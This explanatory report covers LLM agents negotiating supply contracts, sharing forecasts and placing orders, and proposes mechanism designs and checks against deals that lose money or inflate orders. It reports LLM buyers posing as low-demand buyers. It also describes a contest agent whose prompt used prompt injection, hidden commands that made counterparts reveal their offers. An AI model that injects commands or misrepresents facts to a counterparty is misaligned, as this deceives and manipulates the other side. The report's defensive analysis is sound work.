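| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% | 0% |

By far the largest loss came from delay. Sellers that moved first opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two efficient orders, so their opening quantity suited neither case. Buyers that moved first proposed suitable quantities, but the agents then haggled over the price. How much delay matters in practice depends on how much value is lost each round. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so a discount of 10% or more per round is a stress test, as Liang and Xu acknowledge. Such a discount is more realistic where a person has to approve every counteroffer.

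The loss-making deals came mostly from two models that do not reason before answering. Such deals made up 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's agreements and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, compared with 2.9% for the third baseline, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does reason. The prompts forbade these deals, and the failures were largely arithmetic errors. One buyer offered 2,400 for 40 units with expected revenue of about 2,161 and said this left a small profit. One seller asked 900 for goods that cost 1,350 to make.

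Another language model read the messages and private reasoning and judged that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. In theory, impatient buyers should misrepresent their demand most, but these agents did so least when impatient. No human validated the labels, so the rates are rough.

### Who gets the profit

The split depended heavily on the vendor. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers took on average 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu also paired the three flagships with one another. Together with the core experiment, this gives the buyer's share for every combination:

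| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini-3-Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 43.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4% | 79.0% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-Max was the best buyer of the three models and the worst seller, a difference that a general capability ranking would not reveal. Against each seller, it took a larger share than the other two buyers did, although its lead over Gemini was under 5 points when GPT-5.2 was selling. It also took more rounds, which would cancel some of the advantage for a buyer in a hurry. Liang and Xu emphasize Gemini's strength because it took an average of 66.7% as a buyer against the other two vendors, more than either rival did. But that average includes negotiations with Qwen3-Max as the seller. Qwen3-Max as a buyer faced this weakest seller only when playing itself, and its average against other vendors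 leaves those negotiations out.

Of two OpenAI models, the stronger did better as both seller and buyer. GPT-5.2 earned 931 selling to GPT-5-mini, which earned 680 when the roles were reversed. Anthropic's Project Deal found a similar advantage with real goods. It ran four copies of its employee marketplace, two with only Claude Opus 4.5 agents and two in which each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Opus's average advantage was about $2.50 per item, which is large relative to the median price of $12. Yet people rated the fairness of deals almost identically for the two models, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, so user complaints are a poor way to detect a weak negotiator.

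LLM agents also tended to split the profit more evenly than theory predicts. When the seller was much more patient than the buyer, the buyer's equilibrium share was 13% of the profit, but LLM buyers got 40.2%. When the buyer was much more patient, LLM buyers got 70.9% instead of 91%. A firm with a strong bargaining position would lose some profit by delegating negotiation to these models.

### What the prompt can change

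Stated patience affected the split more than any other factor Liang and Xu varied in the core experiment. They attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to it, but all the factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation, so individual deals remained hard to predict.

They then asked whether a principal should tell its agent the truth about its patience. When the principal's real discount factor was 0.9, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, if the prompt gave the true figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better when the prompt made them less patient than their principal. GPT-4o-mini gained 278 this way, compared with an average possible joint profit of about 1,560. With a real factor of 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers when told it was 0.9.

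These gains probably overstate what a firm could achieve. The researchers picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which favors a setting that did well by luck. They also gave the other agent the false figure as a fact about the game. Between real firms, a claim to be patient is cheap talk (a message that costs nothing to send and binds nobody), so a sensible counterpart would discount it.

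Instructions about negotiating style seem to matter less, though the evidence is mixed. In Project Deal, sellers who told their agents to negotiate aggressively got about $6 more per item, but they had also told their agents to ask for more. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found that the aggressive instructions had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

A much larger study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), did find effects. In its competition, 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and every agent met every other in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job. The published version counts more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan, the business school involved. Agents whose prompts emphasized warmth reached more agreements but got worse terms in those deals. Agents with dominant prompts got better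 terms. These are correlations, and the prompts also differed in many other ways. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that most often accepted losses in Liang and Xu's tests.

The prompt that claimed the most value had its agent use prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the counterpart reveal the offers it was prepared to make. The agent then pushed for terms at least that good. Its counterparts rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with, which kept it from winning overall. The winning prompt told its agent to work out its goals, limits and tactics in writing before the talks and to keep those notes from the other side. A bad impression carries no penalty in a one-off purchase, so a firm should expect injection attempts wherever the other side can send free text.

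### Choices for a deployment

One defense is to let agents exchange only numbers. When Liang and Xu repeated their core experiment without messages, agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4% and the share of possible profit from 95.4% to 92.8%. The flagship models still agreed every time and lost only 0.6 points of profit, so strong models can do without the channel that the injection prompt used with little loss. Removing messages also changed the split between the parties. GPT-4o-mini's buyer share rose from 39.8% to 64.1%, while Gemini-3-Pro's fell from 53.9% to 50.2%.

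Firms that want their agents to keep exchanging messages can still take the binding terms only from labeled fields. A filter on the A2A channel can check those fields. The labels should include units, because in four of Liang and Xu's deals GPT-4o-mini put a price per unit in the field for the total payment. Terms that are hard to express as numbers, such as acceptable quality, will still need words, and those can lead to disputes over breach.

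Before an agent can accept a contract, a check that runs outside the model should confirm that the deal is profitable. In Liang and Xu's game, the seller's check is whether the payment covers 30 per unit, and the buyer's is whether 60 times expected sales covers the payment. The check has to calculate profit from the whole contract, because a rule against selling below unit cost would reject the revenue-sharing terms above, where the supplier charges 1 for a case that costs 2 and still earns 160. The check should also compare the deal with the firm's best alternative. A retailer that can make 80 under a plain wholesale price should refuse a buyback contract that leaves it a profit of 50.

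Such a check protects each firm from a bad deal but recovers little of the lost joint profit. Before discounting, the agents in the core experiment missed 4.56% of the possible profit. Loss-making deals accounted for 0.56 points of that and failed negotiations for 1.11. The remaining 2.89 came from acceptable deals for the wrong quantity, which a newsvendor calculation in ordinary code would mostly have avoided.

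Where the supplier's cost is known or can be audited, the buyback formula allows a simpler protocol. The agents bargain only over λ, the retailer's share of the profit. Code then sets the wholesale price and the buyback together, and the retailer chooses the quantity from its own forecast. A cap on the number of rounds limits the bargaining, and a person takes over if the agents reach it without agreeing.

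The choice of model depends on whether a company runs both sides of the negotiation or only one. A company that runs both should avoid pairings that lower the total profit. Among the flagship models, pairs with Qwen3-Max as the seller realized 91.9% of the possible profit when GPT-5.2 was the buyer and 94.0% when Gemini-3-Pro was, compared with over 98% when Qwen3-Max was the buyer. A company that runs one side seldom knows which model it will face, since A2A does not require the other firm to reveal it. It can test each candidate in the role it will play, against several likely opponents and with the company's own contract terms, and repeat the tests whenever a vendor updates a model.

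## Getting honest forecasts and orders from customers

A buyback can lead a retailer to order the right amount without revealing its forecast. But a supplier that must build capacity before the order arrives needs the forecast itself, and a retailer that doesn't pay for the capacity has a reason to inflate the forecast. *Contracting to Assure Supply* (Lariviere and Cachon, 2001) studies this problem for a manufacturer that buys a critical component from a single supplier. The manufacturer sends a forecast and a contract, the supplier builds capacity, and the manufacturer then updates its forecast and places a final order. If the supplier doesn't trust the first forecast, the supply chain performs worse.

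Such early forecasts are common in some industries. *Simple Relational Contracts to Motivate Capacity Investment* (Taylor and Plambeck, 2007) describes how buyers of semiconductor equipment share forecasts that serve as informal orders. Suppliers commit production to these forecasts only to the extent that they believe them.

### Why a free forecast carries no information

The drinks retailer again buys each case for 6 and sells it for 10, and each case costs the supplier 2 to make. This time the retailer orders after it sees demand, so it has no unsold stock. The supplier has to set up capacity beforehand, at a further 2 per case, and idle capacity is worthless. Before the capacity cost, each firm earns 4 per case sold, or 8 in total. The retailer has a private forecast f, and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere within 20 cases of it.

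Suppose f is either 80 or 120, and the supplier thinks both equally likely. By the newsvendor rule, a supplier that knew f would build capacity for exactly f cases, because the last case would have an even chance of selling and its expected revenue, 4 × ½, would equal its cost of 2. If f were 80 and the supplier knew it, the retailer would sell 75 cases on average and earn 300. If the retailer instead claimed that f was 120 and the supplier believed the claim, the extra capacity would cover any demand, and the retailer would earn 320. The supplier's profit would fall from 140 to 80.

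The supplier can't solve this by discounting every forecast by a fixed amount, because the retailer's agent would add the same amount back. More capacity never hurts the retailer, whatever its forecast, so if one message led to more capacity than another, the retailer would have no reason to send the other one. In equilibrium, the supplier learns nothing from the message and builds the 100 cases that suit its prior beliefs. The retailer then earns 360 on average and the supplier 160. If the retailer could prove its forecast, it would earn 380 and the supplier 180, so its lack of credibility hurts the retailer too.

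Whether a customer has reason to overstate or understate demand depends on the decision the forecast affects. In Liang and Xu's price negotiations, buyers with high demand gained by posing as buyers with low demand. A retailer's agent may have reason to give a low forecast to the supplier's sales agent and a high one to the supplier's capacity planner, so the supplier should at least compare the two.

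Repeat business can make a free forecast credible. In the example, a lie gains the retailer 20 once. If the supplier then ignored all later forecasts, the retailer would lose an average of 20 per season, so it does better by being honest if a profit next season is worth at least half as much as the same profit now. This assumes the supplier notices the lie at once, which it would here because forecasts of 80 and 120 imply different ranges of demand. If the retailer added only 10 to its forecast, demand would fall below the claimed range just a quarter of the time, so the retailer could expect to keep up the lie for several seasons.

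### Charging for reserved capacity

A single company that owned both firms would add capacity until 8 times the chance of using the last case equaled 2. That chance is 1/4, so it would build f + 10. The retailer will choose the same amount if it has to pay the right fee for each case of capacity it reserves. With a fee r, it reserves until

4(1 − F(K)) = r

where K is the reserved capacity and F(K) is the probability that demand is at most K. With r = 1, the retailer reserves f + 10, and the supplier can subtract 10 to learn the forecast.

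The fee works because the retailer receives half of the total margin and now pays half of the capacity cost, so it values one more case as a single owner of both businesses would. The fee should equal the capacity cost times the retailer's share of the margin, so the supplier has to know that share. If the retailer's margin were 5 instead of 4, the retailer would reserve f + 12, and the supplier would overestimate the forecast by 2.

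The fee alone raises joint profit but moves a lot of money to the supplier. A fixed payment from the supplier to the retailer corrects this without changing the retailer's choice, because the payment doesn't depend on the reservation.

| Arrangement | Capacity if f = 80 | Capacity if f = 120 | Retailer's average profit | Supplier's average profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier ignores the forecast | 100 | 100 | 360 | 160 | 520 |
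| Supplier somehow learns the true forecast | 80 | 120 | 380 | 180 | 560 |
| Fee of 1 per reserved case | 90 | 130 | 285 | 285 | 570 |
| Fee of 1, and supplier pays a fixed 100 | 90 | 130 | 385 | 185 | 570 |

With the fixed payment, each firm does better than when the supplier ignores the forecast, whether f is 80 or 120. The last arrangement also outperforms one in which the supplier knows the truth, because a supplier that bears the whole cost of capacity builds too little even with perfect information.

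This all assumes that the supplier builds what the retailer reserves. *Contracting to Assure Supply* distinguishes forced compliance, where a supplier that accepts the contract has little choice over capacity, from voluntary compliance, where it has considerable choice. In the example, a supplier that collected the fee on 130 cases but quietly built only 120 would gain 5, and the retailer would lose 15. If the retailer can inspect the capacity, it can pay the fee only on what the supplier has built, and the supplier then wants to build all 130. If it can't, it can get the same effect by charging the supplier a penalty of 4 for each reserved case it orders but doesn't receive. The penalty may be easier to automate, since a checking agent needs only the reservation, the order and the delivery record.

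### Menus and advance purchases

Özer and Wei (2006), in *Strategic Commitments for an Optimal Capacity Decision Under Asymmetric Forecast Information*, derive a reservation contract in which the total fee is a nonlinear function of the quantity, so the fee per case can vary. The retailer in effect chooses from a menu of packages, each with a quantity and a total fee, and its choice reveals its forecast.

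A supplier that designs the menu for its own profit will offer less than the efficient capacity to a retailer with a low forecast. Suppose the retailer could earn 200 elsewhere, whatever its forecast. The supplier's best menu is then 80 cases of capacity for 100 or 130 cases for 255. With a forecast of 80, the retailer earns 200 from the small package and only 65 from the large one. With a forecast of 120, it earns 220 from either, so a token discount on the large package is enough to make it choose that one. The supplier puts 80 cases in the small package instead of the efficient 90 to make it less attractive to a retailer with a high forecast, which lets the supplier charge more for the large package. With 90 cases in the small package, the supplier would earn 7.5 less on average, but the two firms together would earn 5 more.

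Özer and Wei's other contract has the customer place a firm order before the supplier secures capacity. A retailer with a forecast of 120 will sell at least 100 cases, so it can order 77 in advance at no risk. A retailer with a forecast of 80 might not sell 77. If it ordered that many in advance to make its forecast look like 120, it would spend 21.7 on average on cases it couldn't sell, which is more than the 20 it would gain from the lie. The supplier can therefore take an advance order of 77 as evidence of the higher forecast, which it couldn't do with a message alone.

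But the supplier still bears the full cost of idle capacity, so it would build only 120 cases for that retailer instead of 130. Özer and Wei show that adding a suitable payback agreement, under which the customer compensates the supplier for unused capacity, can bring capacity to the best level for the chain. In the example, the retailer pays 1.33 per idle case. This payment also directly penalizes exaggeration. A retailer with a forecast of 80 that claimed 120 would get 130 cases of capacity, leave 50 idle on average and earn 253 instead of the 300 it would earn by reporting honestly. Here that loss deters the lie even without an advance order, though the retailer needs some way to confirm that the idle capacity exists.

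Another option is to tie a minimum order to the forecast, as in the contract that *Supplier Commitment and Production Decisions Under a Forecast-Commitment Contract* analyzes. If the retailer must buy at least 64% of what it forecasts, it no longer gains by claiming 120 when its true forecast is 80. It still gains by claiming 90, because the minimum order would be 58 cases, which it is sure to sell, and the extra capacity would raise its profit from 300 to 315. A percentage high enough to deter small exaggerations would also sometimes leave honest retailers with unsold cases.

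Commitments like these are normal where capacity is expensive. *Long term contracting in semiconductor markets*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that long-term supply agreements generally require buyers to prepay or to accept take-or-pay terms, under which they pay for a fixed volume of finished devices or reserved wafer capacity whether or not they take it. The guide warns that buyers can regret these terms if their demand forecasts weaken or secondary market prices fall. A firm that lets an agent reserve capacity should therefore limit the total commitment in code, since one bad forecast can bind the firm well beyond the next order.

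Özer and Wei find that the choice between their contracts depends mainly on how much more the customer knows than the supplier and on the risk-adjusted profit margin. *Competition and Cooperation in a Two-Stage Supply Chain with Demand Forecasts* examines a chain where the supplier and the retailer each have their own forecast. Sharing the forecasts could hurt either firm or the chain as a whole unless a transfer aligns the firms' incentives, so some incentive of this kind should be in place before the agents start exchanging forecasts.

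### How people and language models treat free forecasts

Özer, Zheng and Chen tested the theory on people in 2011. In the version that researchers later repeated with LLMs, a manufacturer earned 25 per unit sold and paid nothing for capacity. Its supplier earned 75 per unit sold and paid 60 per unit of capacity. Demand was 250, plus a signal between −150 and 150 that only the manufacturer saw, plus a random shock between −75 and 75. The manufacturer sent a free message about its signal, and the supplier then chose capacity. To maximize its profit, the supplier would build about 159 units if it ignored the message, or 205 plus the reported signal if it fully believed the message.

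In theory, the messages should have been unrelated to the signals, and suppliers should have ignored them. But manufacturers with higher signals sent higher messages, and suppliers built more when they received them. Several research groups have since replicated this result with new participants. So people can convey some information through a free forecast, even though the payoffs give them no reason to. How much people trust a partner depends on who the partner is. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in Supply Chains* (Özer, Zheng and Ren, 2014), a follow-up in China and the United States, found that the prospect of a long-term relationship sustained trust among Chinese partners.

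Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, had 11 language models play the same game as part of a replication of nine operations experiments. For each model, they simulated 40 manufacturers and 40 suppliers over 30 rounds. They adapted the instructions from the human study and set the goal of maximizing profit. Ten of the 11 models reproduced both effects at the 1% significance level. The exception was LLaMA-3B, the smallest model, which sent informative messages as a manufacturer but hardly reacted to them as a supplier.

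These tests show that the messages carried information, but not that they were honest, since a manufacturer that always added 50 to its signal would pass just as easily. The slopes are a little more informative. When the signal rose by one unit, GPT-4's message rose by 0.39 and Qwen-32B's by 0.99. Qwen-72B's messages mostly stayed close to the true signal, so it gave up profit it could have gained by exaggerating. As a supplier, it often built more capacity than even complete trust would justify, which is costly when capacity costs 60 and a sale earns 75. The exact slopes are uncertain because the paper gives two values for some suppliers' responses, such as 0.40 and 0.62 for LLaMA-70B.

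The models did much worse at matching the full range of human choices. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the model's answers would have to move to match the human distribution. For capacity, it ranged from 37 units for LLaMA-70B to 254 for LLaMA-8B, which had passed both tests. The LLaMA-8B gap was larger than average demand. One reason is that when demand was uncertain, the models tended to settle on one quantity and repeat it, while people kept adjusting. Tests of a capacity contract on simulated suppliers will therefore show less variety than real suppliers would.

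A newsvendor experiment in the same study had a similar result. For a high-profit product, the best order was 225, but the six models with reported averages ordered between 117 and 184 on average. For a low-profit product, the best order was 75, and they averaged between 110 and 171. People also order too little of high-profit products and too much of low-profit ones, but their orders vary widely, while the models' orders cluster on a few values. The size of the errors matters more to a deployer than their resemblance to human ones, and is another reason to leave the newsvendor calculation to ordinary code.

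How a contract describes a fee can also matter. In another of the nine experiments, a manufacturer offered the same two-part price either as a fixed fee plus a price per unit or as a quantity discount. People rejected the fixed fee more often, so the discount version led to higher joint profit. Only five of the 11 models reproduced that difference. Qwen-7B rejected every contract in both versions. As a retailer, GPT-4o mini priced less accurately when given the discount formula, with its mean squared error rising from 2.99 to 5.96. A capacity menu for agents should therefore list the total price of each package rather than a formula for calculating it.

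None of the models in the study used a reasoning mode, and most are now two or more generations old, so their honesty may be a poor guide to how current agents behave. In Malenfant's game, GPT-5.6 Sol switched behavior almost exactly where its stated payoff switched, and an agent that attentive to payoffs could well discover that exaggeration carries no penalty. Even if a customer's agent has given honest forecasts so far, the supplier can't be sure they will stay honest after the customer changes the agent's model or prompt.

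Software trained directly on profit gives a rough idea of what such an agent might learn. In *Sharing is caring*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) used reinforcement learning, without language models, to train a factory agent and a retailer agent. The factory, rather than the retailer, could lie, by misreporting its stock. With high demand, the factory earned 1,711 when it always lied, 1,693 when it always told the truth and 1,696 when it sent nothing. With low demand, telling the truth was best for both. The gain from lying is only about 1%, and it may not be real. When the factory could choose among all three policies, it earned 1,672, less than under any single policy, so training had evidently not found the best one. The lies were also random numbers, so a retailer would learn to ignore the figure but would not be misled in any particular direction.

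### Orders in a shortage

A firm order commits the customer to buy, so it is usually more credible than a forecast. This changes when supply runs short and the supplier shares it out according to what each customer ordered. Suppose a supplier has 100 cases for two retailers, one that needs 80 and another that needs 40. Under proportional rationing, each gets the same fraction of its order, so honest orders bring them 66.7 and 33.3. If the smaller retailer orders 53.3 instead, its share is

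100 × 53.3/(80 + 53.3) = 40

which is exactly what it needs, and the larger retailer drops to 60.

The larger retailer's agent can respond by ordering 213 cases to restore its 80, and the smaller one can answer with 142. They can keep raising their orders indefinitely because they need 120 cases between them and only 100 exist. If the supplier caps orders at 300, the larger retailer orders 300 and the smaller one 200. They receive 60 and 40, and the supplier sees orders for 500 cases when the true need is 120. Two agents that can revise their orders within seconds could reach the cap before anyone notices. The inflated orders then pass up the chain and contribute to the bullwhip effect.

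Uniform allocation removes the incentive. The supplier sets a common limit and gives each retailer its order or the limit, whichever is smaller, choosing the limit so that the allocations add up to the supply. With a supply of 100 and orders of 80 and 40, the limit is 60, and the retailers receive 60 and 40. A retailer that gets its full order has nothing to gain from ordering a different amount. A retailer held to the limit can't get more by ordering more, because the limit then depends only on the supply and the other retailers' orders. Ordering less than the limit would only reduce its allocation. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, and it needs no payments.

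As with auctions, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here, because each retailer wants as much as possible up to its need. Yves Sprumont proved in 1991 that, for such preferences, uniform allocation is the only strategy-proof rule that treats all buyers alike and hands out the whole supply without giving any buyer more than it needs.

Cachon and Lariviere showed in 1999 that no allocation rule that makes retailers order exactly what they need also maximizes the retailers' total profit. For example, suppose a retailer's first case is worth 10 to it, and the value of each further case falls steadily, reaching zero when its need is met. The total value is highest when both retailers receive the same fraction of their needs. This is the proportional split of 66.7 and 33.3, which is worth 583, while the uniform split of 60 and 40 is worth 575. But the supplier can't obtain the extra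 8 just by announcing proportional rationing, because retailers that inflate their orders up to the cap also end up with 60 and 40.

A supplier that prefers proportional rationing can reduce order inflation by making orders binding. If there is no shortage, the smaller retailer receives all 53.3 cases it ordered and pays 80 for the 13.3 it can't sell. If there is a shortage, it gains 6.7 cases at a margin of 4 each, for an extra profit of 26.7. The false order is therefore profitable only if the chance of a shortage is above 75%. If the retailer can cancel for free, the false order is profitable whenever a shortage is possible. An ordering protocol should therefore make the quantity binding when the agent submits it.

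Under uniform allocation, a customer can get more than its share by ordering under several identities. If the larger retailer orders through four agents that appear to be separate firms, each asking for 20 cases, the limit falls to 20. The four agents receive 80 cases between them, and the smaller retailer receives 20 instead of 40. This problem is more serious with software agents than with people, because creating another agent costs almost nothing and a signed Agent Card doesn't prove that two agents serve different principals. The supplier has to apply the limit to each legally distinct customer, not to each agent. It should also restrict resale, because a retailer that needs only 40 cases will want more if it can sell the surplus at a profit.

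None of the nine experiments that Zhang and colleagues repeated involves rationing, so their results are little evidence of how LLM agents order in a shortage. A supplier or retailer can test this with the two-retailer example by giving an agent a need of 40, a rival order of 80 and a supply of 100, then comparing its orders under the two rules. An agent that maximizes profit should order about 53 under proportional rationing and has no reason to order more than 40 under uniform allocation. The prediction for uniform allocation still needs checking, because Hoshino and colleagues found that a strategy-proof matching rule did not always make LLM agents more truthful. If the agent inflates its order under both rules, it may have misunderstood uniform allocation, and the supplier could try explaining plainly that a larger order won't bring more cases.

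## Keeping order swings from growing along the chain

Inflated orders in a shortage are only one cause of the bullwhip effect. Most other causes don't involve false reports, so a supplier that only checks whether its customers are honest will miss them. The best-known way to study the effect is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s that researchers now also run with LLM agents.

### The Beer Game

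A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain. Each week, every player ships as much as it can of the order from the stage below, owes the rest as backlog, and decides how much to order from the stage above. The players can't talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and each case of backlog costs 1. In the traditional setup, an order takes two weeks to reach the next stage, and the goods take two more to arrive. Customers buy 4 cases a week at first, then 8 for the rest of the game.

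Demand changes only once in the game, yet players' orders swing widely. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, traced these swings to players who forgot about goods they had ordered but not yet received, and so kept ordering more until the first goods arrived. Most players also blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, argued that rational players could also produce the swings, because a player who doesn't know the demand pattern should treat a jump in orders as a sign of higher future demand and order extra. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, tested this by telling 11 student teams that weekly demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 8. The players then had nothing to learn about demand from past orders, but the swings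 still grew up the chain, and the players still gave too little weight to goods on order. Five teams of logistics professionals produced similar results.

### Which causes are incentive problems

Lee and colleagues start from a retailer whose orders vary exactly as much as its sales. This retailer faces stable demand and unlimited supply, pays no fixed cost per order and always buys at the same price. Each of the four causes appears when one of these conditions fails.

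| What changes | How the retailer responds | Does a false report pay? | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past sales help predict future sales | Raises its target stock after a good week and orders more than it sold | No | Share sales data, shorten lead times, or let one firm forecast and order for the chain |
| Supply may run short | Orders more than it needs | Yes | Allocate by past sales, share capacity data, limit cancellations |
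| Each order has a fixed cost | Orders rarely and in large batches | No | Cheaper ordering, mixed truckloads, fixed delivery days |
| The price varies | Stocks up when the price is low | No, but the supplier's discounts reward the swing | Constant prices |

The retailer gains by misreporting only in a shortage. Price changes create a different incentive problem, because the retailer orders honestly but the supplier's discounts lead it to order a lot at once. The supplier can fix this by changing its pricing, without checking whether anyone is honest.

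When goods are scarce, a supplier can allocate them by past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. This removes the retailer's reason to inflate its orders but gives it a reason to inflate its sales record. The supplier should therefore get sales data directly from the retailer's point-of-sale system, not from the retailer's agent.

Batching matters because software often runs on a schedule. Suppose five shops each sell an average of 10 cases a day, with a standard deviation of 2, and each orders once every five working days. By Lee and colleagues' formulas, if each shop has its own ordering day, the supplier's daily orders have a standard deviation of 4.5 cases, the same as total daily sales. The standard deviation rises to 45 cases if the shops pick their days independently at random, and to 100 if every shop's agent orders on Monday morning. A supplier can avoid these larger swings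 by assigning each customer's agent a different day.

The Beer Game has unlimited factory capacity, constant prices and no fixed cost per order. Experiments with it therefore show how agents forecast and keep track of stock, but not how they behave in a shortage or a sale.

### How forecasting multiplies variance

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculate how much a common ordering rule amplifies swings. Each week the retailer averages its last p weeks of sales and orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on order, up to L times that average, where L is the lead time in weeks. If it sells one extra case this week, it replaces that case and raises its target by L/p. After p weeks, the extra sale drops out of the average and the retailer orders L/p less. If sales in different weeks are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

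(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

If the retailer also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecast errors, the true ratio is at least this high. The formula allows negative orders, as if the retailer could return surplus stock for free, but Chen and colleagues found in simulations that this had little effect on the result.

With L = 2 and p = 5, one stage multiplies the variance by at least 2.12. The drinks retailer in the opening example held three weeks of demand and forecast from the latest week alone, so L was 3, p was 1 and the ratio was 25. Averaging 12 weeks would lower the ratio to 1.6.

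When each stage forecasts from the orders it receives, these factors multiply. Four stages with L = 2 and p = 5 give 2.12⁴, or about 20. If every stage forecasts from the retailer's sales data instead, the lead times add up to 8, and the ratio for the factory's orders is

1 + 16/5 + 128/25 = 9.3

Sharing the data more than halves the variance, but every stage still changes its target whenever the common average moves. In this example, lengthening the average from five weeks to ten reduces the variance more than sharing the data does. With p = 10, the four-stage ratio is 4.8 without shared data and 3.9 with it, but the forecast takes ten weeks instead of five to catch up with a lasting change in demand.

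Real firms show smaller effects. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* covers 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008 and finds that purchases varied more than sales at about two-thirds of them. The average amplification was 15.8% of demand variability and the median was 6.7%. However, company-wide figures combine many products, so large swings in individual products may cancel out.

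### LLM agents in all four roles

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues put a copy of the same model in each of the four roles and ran each setup 30 times with the same demand. They compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. They mention 12 student groups over three years in the text, but in the appendix they list results from two years and exclude one group from the average because its cost was 208,920.

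The table below lists average costs over 20 weeks. The last three columns add, in order, a spending cap, both the cap and live customer demand, and a reworded goal.

| Model | No help | Live demand data | Spending cap | Demand data and cap | Reworded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – | 3,956 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 | 2,620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 | 1,758 |
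| Qwen-3 4B | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 | 1,236 |

The student groups' costs averaged 3,207, and the best setup's cost was 80% lower. A few very bad results raised that average. The median was 1,735, and five of the eleven groups stayed under 1,100. Without help, GPT-5 mini's cost was a third below the average but above the median. Qwen-3 4B, also without help, had a lower cost than ten of the eleven groups, but the appendix labels its results Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, so it isn't certain which model produced them. The prompt also named the Beer Game, so a model that had read about the game in training might have known that demand would double.

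Average costs also conceal large differences between runs. In 25-week games without help, the results were:

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

Long and colleagues give 46% for Llama 4 in the text and 52% in the table. The 46% figure appears to come from the 20-week game.

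### Agent bullwhip and decision bullwhip

The ordinary bullwhip effect compares weeks within one run. To measure the agent bullwhip, Long and colleagues compare runs within one week. If stage k orders q in week t of run r, they calculate the variance of q across runs, with the demand path held fixed. Agent bullwhip occurs when either of these ratios exceeds 1:

- across stages: (variance at stage k in week t) / (variance at stage k − 1 in week t)
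- over time: (variance at stage k in week t + 1) / (variance at stage k in week t)

Suppose that in week 15 of three runs the retailer orders 7, 8 and 9 cases, and the wholesaler orders 4, 8 and 12. The standard deviation of the wholesaler's orders is four times the retailer's, so the first ratio, which compares variances, is 16. In Long and colleagues' runs with Qwen, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed widely, and more so as the weeks passed.

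Outside the laboratory, demand varies as well. To separate the two influences, Long and colleagues split the variance of an order using the law of total variance, where D is the demand path:

Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)]

The first term is the variance of the average order across demand paths. The second is the average variance between runs on the same path. If an agent orders 8 or 12 on one path and 18 or 22 on another, all equally likely, the averages are 10 and 20. The first term is 25, the second is 4, and the total variance is 29. The decision bullwhip is the growth of the second term up the chain. It persisted when the researchers fixed customer demand at 4 cases every week, so the agents created all of that variation themselves.

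A simplified model in the paper explains why small errors add up. An agent that sets its target one case too high this week orders one case too many, then one too few next week when it corrects the target. If the target errors have variance σ², its orders have variance 2σ². Even if forecasts move so slowly that each stage hardly amplifies the orders it receives, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 8σ² after four stages. Slower forecasts and shared data therefore don't remove variation that starts in the agents' own decisions.

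### What reduced the swings

The spending cap gave each agent a fixed budget and blocked any order that exceeded the remaining funds, which prevented panic buying after a stockout. In the 20-week game it cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 41% for Llama 4 and 3% for Qwen. Llama 4's variation between runs fell from 46% to 37%. In the 25-week game the cap helped Qwen much more, cutting its average cost by 22%, the cost of its worst run by 45% and its variation between runs from 26% to 12%. The researchers set this cap at twice total customer demand, which they knew in advance. A real firm has to estimate demand, and a cap based on last year's sales could block the orders it needs in a surge.

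Telling every agent the current week's customer demand lowered costs by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4, 38% for GPT-4o mini and 7% for Qwen. Chance could explain GPT-5 mini's 18% reduction, Qwen's 7%, and Qwen's 3% reduction from the 20-week cap, because the average of 30 runs has a standard error of about 8% when runs vary by 45%.

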